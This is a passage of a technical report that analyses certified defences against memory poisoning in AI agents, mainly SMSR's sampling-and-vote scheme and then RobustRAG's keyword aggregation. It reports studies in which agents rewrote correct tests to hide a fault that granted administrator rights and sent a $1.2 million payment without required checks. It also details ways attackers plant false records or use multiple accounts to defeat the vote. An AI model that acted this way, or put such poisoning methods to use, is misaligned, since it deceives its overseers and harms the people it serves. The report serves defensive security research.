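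p = 1 − C(m − t', k) / C(m, k).

With one malicious entry, this is 5/20 = 25%. With two, it is 1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) = 44.7%, and with three, 60.1%. An attacker cannot get more entries into the pool than into the memory, so an operator who does not know t' can safely use t instead.

SMSR gives every entry in the pool the same chance of being drawn, whatever its rank, so an attacker's entry that matches the question perfectly is no more likely to be drawn than any other. Sharma simulated 300,000 draws, and the share of contaminated samples was within 0.06 percentage points of the formula's prediction.

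The next step counts contaminated runs. SMSR draws each sample afresh, so the runs are independent and the number of contaminated ones follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in several tosses of a biased coin. The proof then assumes the worst about the language model, namely that every contaminated run produces the malicious answer, even if the sample also contained the true record. It assumes that clean runs never do so. A malicious majority among n runs therefore requires at least half of them to be contaminated, which gives Sharma's Theorem 2:

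Pr[the returned answer is malicious] ≤ δ = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over all whole numbers i from n/2, rounded up, to n. Each term is the probability that exactly i runs are contaminated.

With one malicious entry and five runs, the probability that exactly three runs are contaminated is 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² = 8.8%. The probability is 1.5% for exactly four and 0.1% for all five, so the bound δ is 10.4% in total. Two malicious entries raise the bound to 40.2%, and three raise it to 68.4%.

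The bound covers every text an attacker could write because the calculation doesn't depend on the wording. A persuasive lie may make more of the contaminated runs go wrong, but the proof already assumes that all of them do. If the model repeated the lie in only 80% of contaminated runs, the probability of a malicious majority would fall from 10.4% to 5.8%, calculated here with 0.8 × 25% in place of 25%. The proof's assumption makes the bound looser for such a model, but it also makes the bound hold however often a model repeats the lie.

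Unlike the certificates for classifiers, SMSR's bound requires no estimate of label probabilities. It depends only on t', m, k and the number of runs, so an operator can calculate it before the agent answers any questions. This is possible because Sharma bounds only malicious answers. The proof also assumes that a label needs a majority to win the vote, although the algorithm returns the most frequent of three labels.

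### When more runs help

Adding runs to a majority vote makes a malicious majority less likely if each run is more likely to be clean than contaminated, and more likely if the reverse is true. The table gives δ for m = 20 and k = 5. The values for five runs and those for a single malicious entry are Sharma's, and the other four are calculated here from the same formula.

| Malicious entries in the pool | Contaminated runs | δ with 5 runs | δ with 7 runs | δ with 11 runs |
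|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 38.6% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 71.2% | 75.5% |

With one malicious entry, going from five runs to eleven cuts the bound by two thirds. With two, the same change barely lowers the bound, because each run's 44.7% chance of contamination is so close to half. Getting the bound below 10% would take roughly 150 runs for every question, each with a call to the agent and another to the judge. With three malicious entries, voting is worse than using a single run, which has a 60.1% chance of contamination, while the bound for a five-run vote is 68.4%.

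The dividing line is a contamination probability of one half. In a large pool, a run of k entries is clean with probability of about (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the share of the pool that is malicious. This is greater than one half as long as

s < 1 − 2^(−1/k).

For k = 5, the vote helps only while less than about 12.9% of the candidates are malicious. In a pool of 20, two malicious entries (10%) fall below this limit and three (15%) exceed it. The limit is well below 50% because each run reads five entries, and one malicious entry is enough to contaminate the run. An attacker who controls one candidate in seven can therefore contaminate most runs.

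Smaller samples raise the limit, which is about 21% for k = 3 and 7% for k = 10. In the pool of 20 with three malicious entries, reading three entries per run instead of five would lower the bound from 68.4% to 32.4%, by the same formula. But a question that depends on one genuine record would go unanswered even more often.

The number of runs should also be odd, because the formula counts a tie as a success for the attacker. With one malicious entry, going from five runs to six would raise the bound from 10.4% to 16.9%.

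### How large the pool must be

Enlarging the pool dilutes the malicious entries, which lowers the chance of contamination. Sharma calculates that keeping δ at or below 10% with five runs of five entries requires a pool of at least 21 entries if one is malicious, 39 if two are and 57 if three are, which gives the rule of thumb m ≈ 19t. The standard setting of m = 20 therefore just misses the 10% bound for a single malicious entry. With seven runs, the minimum pool sizes fall to 18, 34 and 50.

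With five runs, the bound is 10% when each run has a contamination probability of about 24.7%. In a large pool, this corresponds to a malicious share of about 5.5%, or one entry in eighteen. Because the bound depends on this share rather than the number of malicious entries, a larger attack budget needs a proportionally larger pool to keep the same bound.

Sharma's paper contradicts this at one point. It says that for t ≥ 5 the bound stays near 1 whatever the size of the pool, if k and the number of runs are both five. The formula does not support that. For t = 5 and m = 95, as the rule of thumb suggests, a sample is clean with probability

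(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) = 75.9%.

The probability of contamination is therefore 24.1%, and δ is about 9.5%. The remark applies to the standard pool of 20, where five malicious entries give a bound of 94.7%. A pool of 93 is enough for a 10% bound against five malicious entries, so an operator who took the remark literally would wrongly conclude that SMSR cannot certify anything against that many.

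Such a pool may be hard to fill with relevant entries, however. It has to contain at least 88 genuine entries for every question, and a company's memory may hold only two or three about its spending limit. The others would be less and less relevant as the pool grew, and each run would still use only five. If each of the ten to fifteen attack queries that Dong and colleagues submitted per target left an entry in the pool, the rule of thumb would require 190 to 285 candidates. This is mathematically possible, but most runs would then include no relevant entries.

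The certificate also depends on how many entries the pool actually contains, which can be fewer than the configured m. Sharma's smaller test store held ten genuine entries, so adding one malicious entry made a pool of 11 even though m was set to 20. Each run was then contaminated with probability 5/11, or 45.5%, and the bound was 41.5% instead of 10.4%. The bound rose to 81.2% with two malicious entries among 12, and to 94.5% with three among 13. The vote therefore gives little protection to a newly installed agent, whose memory is nearly empty, and an operator who calculated the bound from the configured m would not notice.

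### Why the vote counts labels and not wording

SMSR could do without a judge if it returned the most frequent answer. Researchers already use this method, called self-consistency, to improve answers to mathematical questions by having the model solve each problem several times. It works when the answer is a number or a letter, but fails for longer answers because differences in wording split the vote, as Oh and Lee (2025) explain in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*.

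When the memory is poisoned, this failure favours the attacker. Suppose that two of five runs read the false record and both reply "The limit is $50,000." The other three find no relevant record and decline to give a figure, but each words its reply differently. One says that it has no information about spending limits, another suggests asking the finance department, and the third says that the policy documents it has seen do not mention the matter. Each of these replies gets one vote, so the false answer wins with two.

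Sharma calls this the Consistent Minority Effect. The attacker supplies a specific claim that the model can repeat almost word for word, whereas an honest admission of ignorance can be worded in many ways. If the most likely honest wording has probability 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the min-entropy, then the expected number of matching pairs among c honest answers is at most C(c, 2) × 2⁻ᴴ. With three honest answers and H = 10, meaning the most likely wording occurs about once in a thousand replies, this bound is about 0.003, so honest runs will almost never combine their votes.

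Sharma's formal statement that a single malicious run is usually enough to win is too strong. If all five answers are worded differently, they tie with one vote each, and the attacker wins only if the tie-break favours the false answer. Two identical malicious answers win outright if the other three all differ. In the standard pool with one malicious entry, the probability that at least two of five runs are contaminated is 36.7%, calculated here from the binomial formula. Even if every tie went against the attacker, a vote on wording could therefore fail more than three times as often as the 10.4% bound for a majority vote on labels.

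Sharma tested the two ways of counting on the same model outputs, with one trial for each of 15 company scenarios. Each trial used the small store of ten genuine records and one malicious entry from an authenticated user. Counting exact wording let the attack succeed in 14 of the 15 trials (93.3%), while counting labels let it succeed in two (13.3%). Since the samples and answers were identical, the way of counting alone explains the 12 scenarios that turned out differently.

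The size of the gap is less certain than its cause. The rate for counting labels settled at 37.8% in repeated trials, so the earlier 13.3% was low by chance. Sharma did not repeat the count of exact wording. Comparing its original 93.3% with the later figure for labels, labels reduce attack success by a factor of about 2.5 rather than seven. The 93.3% is also higher than expected if the attacker needs two matching answers to win, because in a pool of 11, at least two of five runs are contaminated only 75% of the time. At least one is contaminated 95% of the time, so the attacker may often have won ties, but 15 trials are too few to tell.

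With labels, the three answers that admit ignorance all become "neither" and outvote the two malicious answers. Labels can also help the attacker, because "The limit is $50,000" and "According to policy, the limit is $50,000" now count together as two malicious votes rather than as one vote for each wording. The certificate already accounts for this by counting every contaminated run as a vote for the attacker.

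Other methods group answers by meaning without fixed labels. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) shows a model all the answers together and asks it to pick the most consistent one. Oh and Lee compare numerical summaries of the answers and choose the one closest to the others. Both methods aim to improve answers when nobody is attacking. Showing all the answers to one model would be risky in SMSR, because a malicious entry could make the agent's reply include an instruction to the selecting model. One contaminated run might then decide the whole vote, and the binomial count would no longer limit the attacker's success. SMSR's judge labels each answer separately, so a contaminated run's text can corrupt only its own vote.

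## What SMSR's proof leaves uncovered

With one malicious entry among 20 candidates, at least three of five runs are contaminated 10.4% of the time. Sharma's certificate derives this figure by counting random draws, and the calculation is correct. But an operator wants to know how often an employee will receive a harmful answer. To get from one to the other, the proof makes assumptions about the vote, the judge, the attacker and the kind of harm, and not all of them fit the system the paper describes.

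### A majority in the proof, a plurality in the algorithm

According to the proof, a malicious answer wins only if more than half of the runs give it. But the algorithm returns the most frequent of three labels, which may have less than half of the votes. Suppose seven runs produce three malicious answers, two correct ones and two that give no figure. No label has the four votes needed for a majority, but "malicious" has the most, so the agent tells the colleague that her limit is $50,000.

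The bound for seven runs must therefore allow for three contaminated runs instead of four. With one malicious entry in the standard pool, this raises the bound from 7.1% to 24.4%, calculated here from the same binomial formula. Sharma recommends seven runs to tighten the certificate but did not test that setting.

With five runs, two malicious votes can tie but can't win outright, because the other three votes always give some rival label at least two. The paper does not specify a tie-breaking rule. If ties go to the attacker, two contaminated runs may be enough, and the bound is 36.7% instead of 10.4%. If a coin toss decides, the bound is 23.5%.

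These figures are upper limits that assume the clean runs always split in the attacker's favour. A more typical case is the pool with one genuine and one false record of the spending limit. Suppose every run that reads the false record repeats it, and the other runs answer correctly only if they have read the genuine one. The false answer then wins a five-run vote 25.7% of the time if it wins every tie. Even if it loses every tie, it wins a seven-run vote 11.0% of the time, more than the stated 7.1%.

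The repair is for the agent to return an answer only when its label has more than half of the votes, and otherwise to decline to answer. A malicious answer then again needs three votes out of five or four out of seven, so the original bounds of 10.4% and 7.1% hold. With an odd number of runs, the agent always returns an answer as long as no run gives the malicious one, because one of the two remaining labels has a majority. The rule also makes six runs attractive, since the bound would be 3.8% instead of 16.9%, although a three-three split between "correct" and "neither" would leave the employee without an answer.

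The repaired bound still holds only if clean runs never give the attacker's answer. If a withdrawn policy with a $50,000 limit remains in memory, a run that reads it may well answer $50,000. This genuine record therefore has to count as a second malicious entry in the formula, which raises the five-run bound to 40.2%. An attacker can gain this second entry without inserting it by choosing a claim that an outdated record already supports.

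### What the judge would have to know

The algorithm gives the judge a question and one reply. For the tests, Sharma wrote down the true and false answers in advance. Nobody does this in a working company, so the judge has to label "The limit is $50,000" without them. Sharma notes that a language model cannot check the test company's policies against its own knowledge. The judge is also a language model, so it cannot check them either.

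*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the practice of giving a model a reference answer when it grades other answers as widespread. But a company that had a reliable reference answer to every question could return that answer without using the memory or the vote. The judge could look up the answer in the memory instead, but then it would read the same poisoned entries as the agent. One false record might sway all five labels, and the number of contaminated runs would no longer limit the number of wrong votes. A judge that relied only on its training would be weakest on private facts, which are the main reason to have a memory. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly says that a language model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task.

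If the judge had the correct answers, the vote would be hard to justify, because the agent could discard every reply labelled "malicious" and return one labelled "correct". If the judge also made no mistakes, this would block every malicious answer, however many entries the attacker had planted. SMSR instead returns a malicious answer whenever that label wins the vote. Its certificate holds only if the judge is reliable, which would make the vote unnecessary.

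A mistake by the judge can also do more damage than one wrong vote, because SMSR returns the first reply that carries the winning label. Suppose all clean runs answer correctly, and the malicious entry is worded so that the judge labels the resulting false answers "correct" too. All five replies then have the same label, so the agent returns the first one, which is false 25% of the time, the same rate as without a vote.

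Sharma accepts that an attacker who can watch the judge's decisions might find false answers that it approves. He calls this substantially harder than fooling the agent alone, suggests changing the judge model and its prompt from time to time, and leaves the judge's resistance to such attacks for future work. An attacker could start by exploiting known biases. *Judging Against the Reference* cites earlier findings that judge models favour answers that are long, well formatted or free of expressed doubt. Two judge models agreed closely in SMSR's tests, which supports the results of those tests but does not show how either model would perform without the prepared answers or against replies written to mislead it.

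A judge that does not know the company's policy might be enough, because it could group the replies by what they claim without deciding which claim is true. It would have to tell "$5,000" from "$50,000" and ignore any instructions hidden in the replies. If clean runs never produce the $50,000 answer, that answer can win a majority only when most runs are contaminated, so the original bound would still hold under the majority rule. Sharma did not test such a judge.

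### Who keeps the attack budget small

Sharma says the certificate is meaningful only for small t, and relies on user quotas, duplicate detection and a log to keep t small. But a quota applies to a single account, while the certificate counts every malicious entry in the pool, whoever wrote it. Three accounts that add one malicious entry each raise the bound from 10.4% to 68.4% while staying within a quota of one.

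Other work often assumes an attacker with several accounts. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, considers one who controls a few user accounts, an outside data feed or a compromised internal program that writes to memory. Extra accounts are hard to get in a company that issues one per employee, but anyone may be able to open ten on a public service. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents share, notes that another agent identity costs almost nothing to create, so a limit on each identity does little to limit the total. *PerMIT* (2026), which offers machine-checked proofs about the integrity of agent memory, states that its guarantees for shared memory need either an authority that vouches for identities or a cost for each new one. Where accounts are free and open to all, there is no finite limit on the attacker.

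Quotas can also count an attacker's entries against honest users. If an attacker emails the same false policy to three employees and each employee's agent saves it to the shared memory, the three entries count against the employees' quotas.

Sharma's duplicate detection would reject a new entry whose embedding is too similar to that of an existing one. A threshold strict enough to block reworded copies of the false record also blocks genuine updates, because "the limit is now $6,000" differs from the old record by little more than a number. The log helps only after somebody notices a problem, and the agent may have answered many questions by then.

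### Agents that store their own false answers

In Sharma's model, an agent writes to memory after each interaction. Suppose the vote fails once and the agent tells a colleague that her limit is $50,000. The agent may then save a summary of the conversation with a valid tag, under an honest user's name. The memory would then contain two malicious entries, although the attacker has done nothing since March. The proof fixes t before a question arrives and does not account for changes to the memory between questions.

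Suppose each false answer leaves another false entry in the pool of 20, other answers leave nothing relevant, and the vote fails as often as the bound allows. By a rough calculation, the second false entry would then appear after about ten questions on average, the third after two or three more, and the fourth after one or two more. With four false entries, the bound on the vote's failure rate is 86%.

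Yang and colleagues found this kind of spread in all five of the memory systems they tested. Of the later tasks for which the agent retrieved poisoned material, 18% to 40%, depending on the system, involved entries that the agent had created or rewritten after the original attack. With attacks tuned to each system, the range was 37% to 63%. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of its saved records, so the agents had repeated the attacker's material in their own actions and replies rather than just copying old entries. *A-MemGuard*, a proposed defence for agent memory, describes the result as a self-reinforcing cycle in which a corrupted outcome becomes a precedent for later ones. Dash and colleagues add that, in agents that refine their own procedures, every run that ends without an error counts as confirmation of all its steps, including one that an attacker inserted.

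Such entries also make cleanup harder. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that draw general rules from their past work. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, and the agent may then derive the same rule again from the record of its actions, so deleting the original does not remove later copies. With SMSR, staff who used the log to remove everything one attacker wrote would miss entries the agent later stored while serving other people.

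Correct answers may be saved too, and these would dilute the false ones. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this in a memory that only grows, as Sharma also assumes. Their agents drew records at random, answered a question and stored the answer. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, all but 3.6% ended with either a fairly clean store or a mostly false one. The outcome depended on how readily the model copied false records, which it did more often as it drew more of them. It also copied them more often for less familiar facts, which is a concern for private company policies. A rule that admitted only entries consistent with the existing store left it about 99% false for every model, because false records were already the majority. The researchers planted an unusually large number of initial errors, so the simulations show how errors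 persist but do not measure how often they arise.

### One question at a time

Even if the number of malicious entries stays at one, the 10.4% applies to a single question. SMSR draws new samples each time, so the failures of different votes are independent as long as the memory does not change. The chance of at least one malicious answer to ten questions about the spending limit is then at most

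1 − (1 − 0.104)¹⁰ ≈ 67%,

or about two in three. An attacker who needs only one oversized order can wait for the vote that fails. Yang and colleagues' results for Memora, where the attack rarely showed in any one task but often showed somewhere in a sequence, have the same pattern.

The same arithmetic applies within one task. An agent that consults its memory five times while preparing an order, with one malicious entry in each pool, has up to a 42% chance of using at least one false answer. To keep the risk over ten questions below 10%, the bound for each question must be about 1%. By Sharma's formula, that requires either 19 runs per question with a pool of 20 or five runs with a pool of 47. Reusing the first answer for everyone would keep the overall risk at 10.4%, but if that answer is false, all ten colleagues receive it.

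### Harm that no attacker planned

The certificate covers only the false claim that the attacker chose, so it does not cover a false record that leads the agent to omit a required signature or make a payment without asking. The counting argument would still hold if "malicious" were defined to include every harmful output, provided that clean runs never produced one. That condition can fail, because an agent can do harm by acting on memories that nobody tampered with.

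In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an obsolete file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it there was no need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it received that note and a serious task in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With the note, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

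Part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. A model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. For example, "No need to check with me" during a clean-up became a standing rule not to ask for confirmation. But the agents still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases when they received the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note.

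Liang and colleagues found similar effects in other kinds of work. Notes from conversations in which users had asked for kindness made Sonnet 4.6 prefer the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Notes from users who had been hurt by uncritical praise instead made Opus 4.7 invent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In another experiment, agents correctly repaired outdated software tests and noted the procedure. When correct tests later caught a real fault, many of the agents rewrote the tests to accept it. In one case, the fault gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. Agents with notes hid the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, compared with none of 15 for agents without notes.

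These effects may not be the same size for an agent in ordinary use. The researchers designed the serious tasks to provoke failures, tested mostly Claude models, and loaded each note automatically. Under SMSR, a single note in a pool of 20 would reach only a quarter of the runs. The effects also vary between models. On a coding benchmark that rewards cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

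SMSR's certificate does not cover misleading notes that the agent itself wrote in honest sessions, because their tags are valid. No attacker is present, so t is zero and the formula gives a bound of 0%, which is true of the attacker's chosen claim but irrelevant to the payment. Counting the notes as malicious entries would not help, because any ordinary conversation can add another and a quota on attackers does not limit them. An operator also could not count them reliably by reading the memory. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

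## What the SMSR experiments found

Sharma tested SMSR on an assistant that answers employees' questions about internal policy at an invented company, Nexora Corp. The 15 questions, each with prepared true and false answers, cover subjects such as spending limits, data retention, firewall settings and the deadline for reporting a data breach. The false entries read like ordinary policy updates. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, served as both the agent and the judge.

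Sharma started with a memory of 10 or 20 genuine, tagged entries and added up to three false ones. Each vote used five runs, each with up to five entries. One pass through the 15 questions gives only a rough success rate, because each question accounts for almost seven percentage points. Sharma therefore repeated the main tests of the vote 30 times, for 450 trials per setting. Most figures for the undefended agent, and for tags without a vote, come from a single pass.

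### Entries without a valid tag

In the first group of tests, the attacker wrote directly to the database. The undefended agent gave the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of trials, whether the attacker used identical copies of a false policy, paraphrases of it, or a false claim inside a plausible research note. With a filter that looked for suspicious keywords, unusual text statistics and entries unlike the rest, the attack still succeeded in 87% to 100% of trials. The filter stopped none of the entries that Sharma wrote to evade it. With SMSR's tags, the attack's success rate was 0% in every setting.

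Since SMSR discards untagged entries before the model reads anything, this result confirms only that the code works as designed.

Tags alone did not stop attacks by an authenticated user, which succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials without voting. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) independently tested a signature check modelled on SMSR's, also without sampling or voting. A component with permission to write to memory added false entries implying that the agent had already completed a safety step, such as checking a data source. Reworded versions of these entries succeeded 99% of the time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 44% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B. Each rate was within about a percentage point of the rate without a defence.

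### One to three tagged entries

The table compares the bound from Sharma's formula with the measured attack success rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, with each rate measured over 450 trials.

| Genuine entries | False entries | Bound | Measured, direct wording | Measured, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% (5.8–10.9%) | not tested |
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% (33.4–42.3%) | 43.1% (38.6–47.7%) |
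| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% (76.1–83.4%) | 83.1% (79.4–86.3%) |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% (89.9–94.7%) | 96.2% (94.0–97.6%) |

The vote kept the attack rare only with 20 genuine entries and one false one. With 10 genuine entries, one false entry succeeded in 37.8% of trials and three succeeded in 92.7%, about as often as with no defence. That increase does not fit Sharma's claim that SMSR degrades gracefully as a persistent attacker adds entries. The larger store might do better against two or three false entries, but Sharma tested it with only one, so he did not check its bounds for two and three experimentally. He also recommends larger pools against more than one false entry, but did not test them.

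Sharma describes the observed rate of 8.0% as comfortably below the 10.4% bound. The interval extends to 10.9%, so the data do not rule out a true rate slightly above the bound.

### Comparing the measurements with the bound

A measured rate below the bound adds little confidence about untried attacks, which only the proof can cover. A rate clearly above the bound would be more informative, because it would mean that the code was faulty or that one of the proof's assumptions did not hold.

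The rates for direct wording stay within four points of the bound as the bound rises from 10% to 95%. This is good evidence that the sampling and counting work as described, and it indicates that Haiku nearly always repeated the false entries in contaminated runs. The binomial formula gives rates of 8.0% and 37.8% if the model repeats them in about 90% and 95% of those runs, respectively, so the proof's worst-case assumption is close to the truth for this model.

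The paraphrased entries are less reassuring, because all three of their rates are above the bound. Each interval includes the bound, and Sharma takes the results as a sign that the bound is tight. But together, the three settings produced about 1,001 successful attacks in 1,350 trials. If the bound holds, the expected number is at most 978. By this report's calculation, an excess that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty even if every true rate were exactly at the bound.

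This is weak evidence of a real violation, but a plausible cause is that the code sometimes resolves two-two ties in the attacker's favour, which the stated bound does not allow for. Publishing the vote counts for each trial would show whether this happened.

Results for individual questions varied more. With one directly worded false entry in the small store, the attack succeeded in 6.7% of trials on the approved vendor list and 56.7% on the deadline for reporting a breach. Five of the 15 questions had rates above the 41.5% bound. That much variation is unsurprising with only 30 trials per question, and even the highest rate is less than two standard deviations above the bound. The bound limits the success rate on each question and can't be used to predict how many questions will fall below it, so Sharma is mistaken in arguing that a bound of 41.5% predicts that about 58% of them will.

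### A false entry that the agent writes itself

In the tests described so far, Sharma put the false entries into the memory. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then saved and tagged a false entry itself, much as in the MINJA attack. Over 150 trials with 20 genuine entries, the attack succeeded 65.3% of the time against the undefended agent and 5.3% of the time against SMSR. The undefended agent rejected the false claim on three of the 15 questions, where the claim was implausible. Without those three questions, the attack's success rate against SMSR would be 6.7% (8 of 120 trials).

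This is the best available measure of how much SMSR helps, because both rates come from stores of the same size. The other fall, from 93.3% to 8.0%, is between an undefended agent that had 10 genuine entries, tested in 15 trials, and a defended agent that had 20 genuine entries. The extra entries may explain some of that fall, since Sunil and colleagues found that genuine memories can weaken an attack without any defence.

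The false entry reached the candidate pool in every trial, but the pool takes 20 entries and the store contained only slightly more, so the trials barely tested retrieval. In a store with thousands of entries, a false one might reach the pool less often, which would make the attack harder. Sharma's experiments do not measure this.

Sharma also repeated the test of one planted entry among 20 genuine ones with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and again measured an attack success rate of exactly 8.0% in 450 trials. He concludes that the defence generalises across model families, but Haiku and Sonnet are both Claude models. The exact match is partly luck, because the success rate depends on how likely each model is to treat the text it is given as true.

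### The judge votes and also keeps score

All these rates depend on the judge's labels. To check them, Sharma had Sonnet relabel 84 answers, 28 from each category, and its labels matched the judge's on 97.6% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.955. No human labelled any answers, and two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

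*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory defences in ordinary use, includes a small human check of the same judge model, Haiku 4.5. The model's grades matched Bhowmik's on 23 of 24 answers to questions about long conversations. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 79% to 99.9%, and none of the answers came from an attack.

In most of Sharma's tests, Haiku both labelled the five answers for the vote and decided whether the attack had succeeded. If it mistakes a false answer for a correct one, SMSR may return that answer, and the experiment will record a success for the defence. The measured rates can therefore miss the most damaging errors. Sonnet's close agreement with Haiku suggests that such errors were rare when the false answers were plainly worded and the judge could compare them with answers prepared in advance. Sharma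 did not test entries written to mislead the judge.

Real memories may also be harder to judge than Nexora's invented policies because, as Sharma notes, they can be longer and more nuanced, with a less obvious line between correct and malicious answers. Some attacks do not require a false statement. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) made agents behave badly by changing which genuine experiences went into the memory, or the order in which the agent combined them. SMSR's experiments did not test this kind of attack.

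### A consistency check with a lower measured rate

Sharma also compared SMSR with a simple consistency check inspired by A-MemGuard. The model answers each question twice, once with the retrieved memories and once from its own knowledge. If the answers conflict, the agent returns the one produced without the memories. With 20 genuine entries and one false one, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials against the consistency check, compared with 8.0% for SMSR.

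Sharma calls the two results comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals do not show that two rates are equal. If the defences were equally good, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time, according to a standard two-proportion test run for this report. The simple check probably blocked the attack more often on these 15 questions.

It did so largely by ignoring the memory. Nexora's spending limit is not in the model's training data, so any answer based on a false record conflicts with the model's answer without memory. An answer based on the genuine record should conflict too, so the check would also discard the correct $5,000. Sharma does not report how often the check gave correct answers without an attack. Rahman and Kim tested an extreme version of this approach, in which the agent never relied on its memory to decide whether a safety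 step was complete. No attack succeeded, but the agent repeated every step it could legitimately have skipped.

The 3.8% does not represent the performance of the full *A-MemGuard* system, which works differently. It derives a separate line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, discards memories whose reasoning differs from the rest, and stores the rejected reasoning as a warning for later tasks. In its developers' tests on a health-records agent, attacks that had always succeeded did so only 6% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and retrieval method.

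The argument for the certificate is that low measured attack success rates may not hold against a new attack. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes an attack on a health-records agent that planted a few false records of completed safety checks, then added ten more that cited the earlier ones. The false records became the consensus, and the attack succeeded in every trial against A-MemGuard. SMSR's vote would probably fail against so many entries too, but its formula gives an upper bound of almost 100% on attack success for 13 malicious entries in a pool of 20. An operator can therefore see in advance that the vote no longer protects the agent, which a success rate measured with one false entry would not show.

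The argument for choosing the defence with the lower measured rate is that real attackers may never find the worst case. A guarantee of at most 10.4% is also weak if the alternative lets through 3.8% of the attacks that people actually use. And the guarantee applies only if the pool contains at most one malicious entry and the judge is reliable. An operator who cannot ensure both conditions has no certificate, and would do better to compare the two defences on realistic attacks, counting correct answers as well as malicious ones. If the operator can ensure both, and a determined attacker has much to gain, the certificate is worth a somewhat higher measured rate.

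Combining SMSR with A-MemGuard could weaken SMSR's guarantee. *MAFIA* (2026), which describes another attack on agent memory, reports that A-MemGuard's checker flagged 72% to 81% of the false records that the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the genuine ones. If such a checker removed 9 of the 19 genuine entries from SMSR's pool of 20 and missed the false one, SMSR would draw its samples from the remaining 11 entries, and the bound would rise from 10.4% to 41.5%.

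## RobustRAG and its successors: answering from separate groups of passages

SMSR draws a fresh sample for every run, so a single malicious entry can appear in three runs out of five and decide the vote. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues first posted in 2024, makes each entry available to only one run, so this cannot happen. They built it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from passages that a search engine or document collection returns. RobustRAG splits the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

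Xiang and colleagues use different symbols from the ones used here for SMSR. They write k for the number of retrieved passages, which is the pool size m here, and k′ for the number of malicious passages in the pool, which is t′ here. Their group size ω corresponds to the sample size k here, and their number of groups m corresponds to the number of runs.

### A vote among separate groups

Xiang and colleagues introduce their proof with multiple-choice questions, where the answers are labels and a simple vote is enough. Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages and puts each in its own group. An attacker who inserts one passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the ten, and the other nine stay the same. If six of the nine lead to answer A and three to answer B, A is ahead by three votes. The malicious passage can add only one vote to B, so A still wins six to four. In general, the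 result cannot change if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is greater than t′.

This lead can be smaller than the 2t + 1 votes that Ghitu and Wicker require, because Xiang and colleagues leave the displaced passage out of their count. The attacker can then only add votes, not take any from the leader.

This certification requires knowing which passages are genuine, and scoring the result requires the correct answer. It can therefore measure robustness on a test set, but an operator facing a live question has neither piece of information. A vote over labels still allows a partial check. By the same arithmetic, if the winning label leads by more than t′ among all votes, including any malicious ones, it also leads among the votes from genuine passages.

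### Counting keywords

RobustRAG has two ways of combining free-text answers without a judge model like SMSR's.

One of RobustRAG's methods for combining answers counts keywords. The model answers from each group separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. RobustRAG discards the "I don't know" outputs and counts how many of the remaining answers contain each keyword, so repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count. It then gives the model the question and an alphabetical list of the keywords that appear in enough answers, without any passages, and the model writes the final answer from that list. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the remaining answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer.

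Suppose the question is about the spending limit and one of ten passages is malicious. Six of the nine genuine passages produce an answer. "$5,000" appears in all six answers, "approval" in four, and "travel" and "quarterly" in one each. If the malicious passage also produces an answer, there are seven, and 20% of seven is 1.4, so a word needs two appearances. The attacker can add at most one appearance to each word, with these results:

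- "$5,000" and "approval" always stay on the list.
- "$50,000" appears in no genuine answer, so it can reach a count of only one and never gets onto the list.
- "Travel" and "quarterly" have one appearance each, so the attacker can get either of them onto the list by repeating it.

The attacker therefore controls only whether two harmless words appear, so the model's final prompt must contain one of four lists. The certification procedure runs the model on all four. If every answer gives the correct limit, no malicious passage can change that, however it is worded. The procedure also covers the case where the malicious passage produces no answer, which here leads to one of the same four lists. With more than 15 such borderline words there would be over 32,768 lists, so the procedure stops and counts the question as uncertified.

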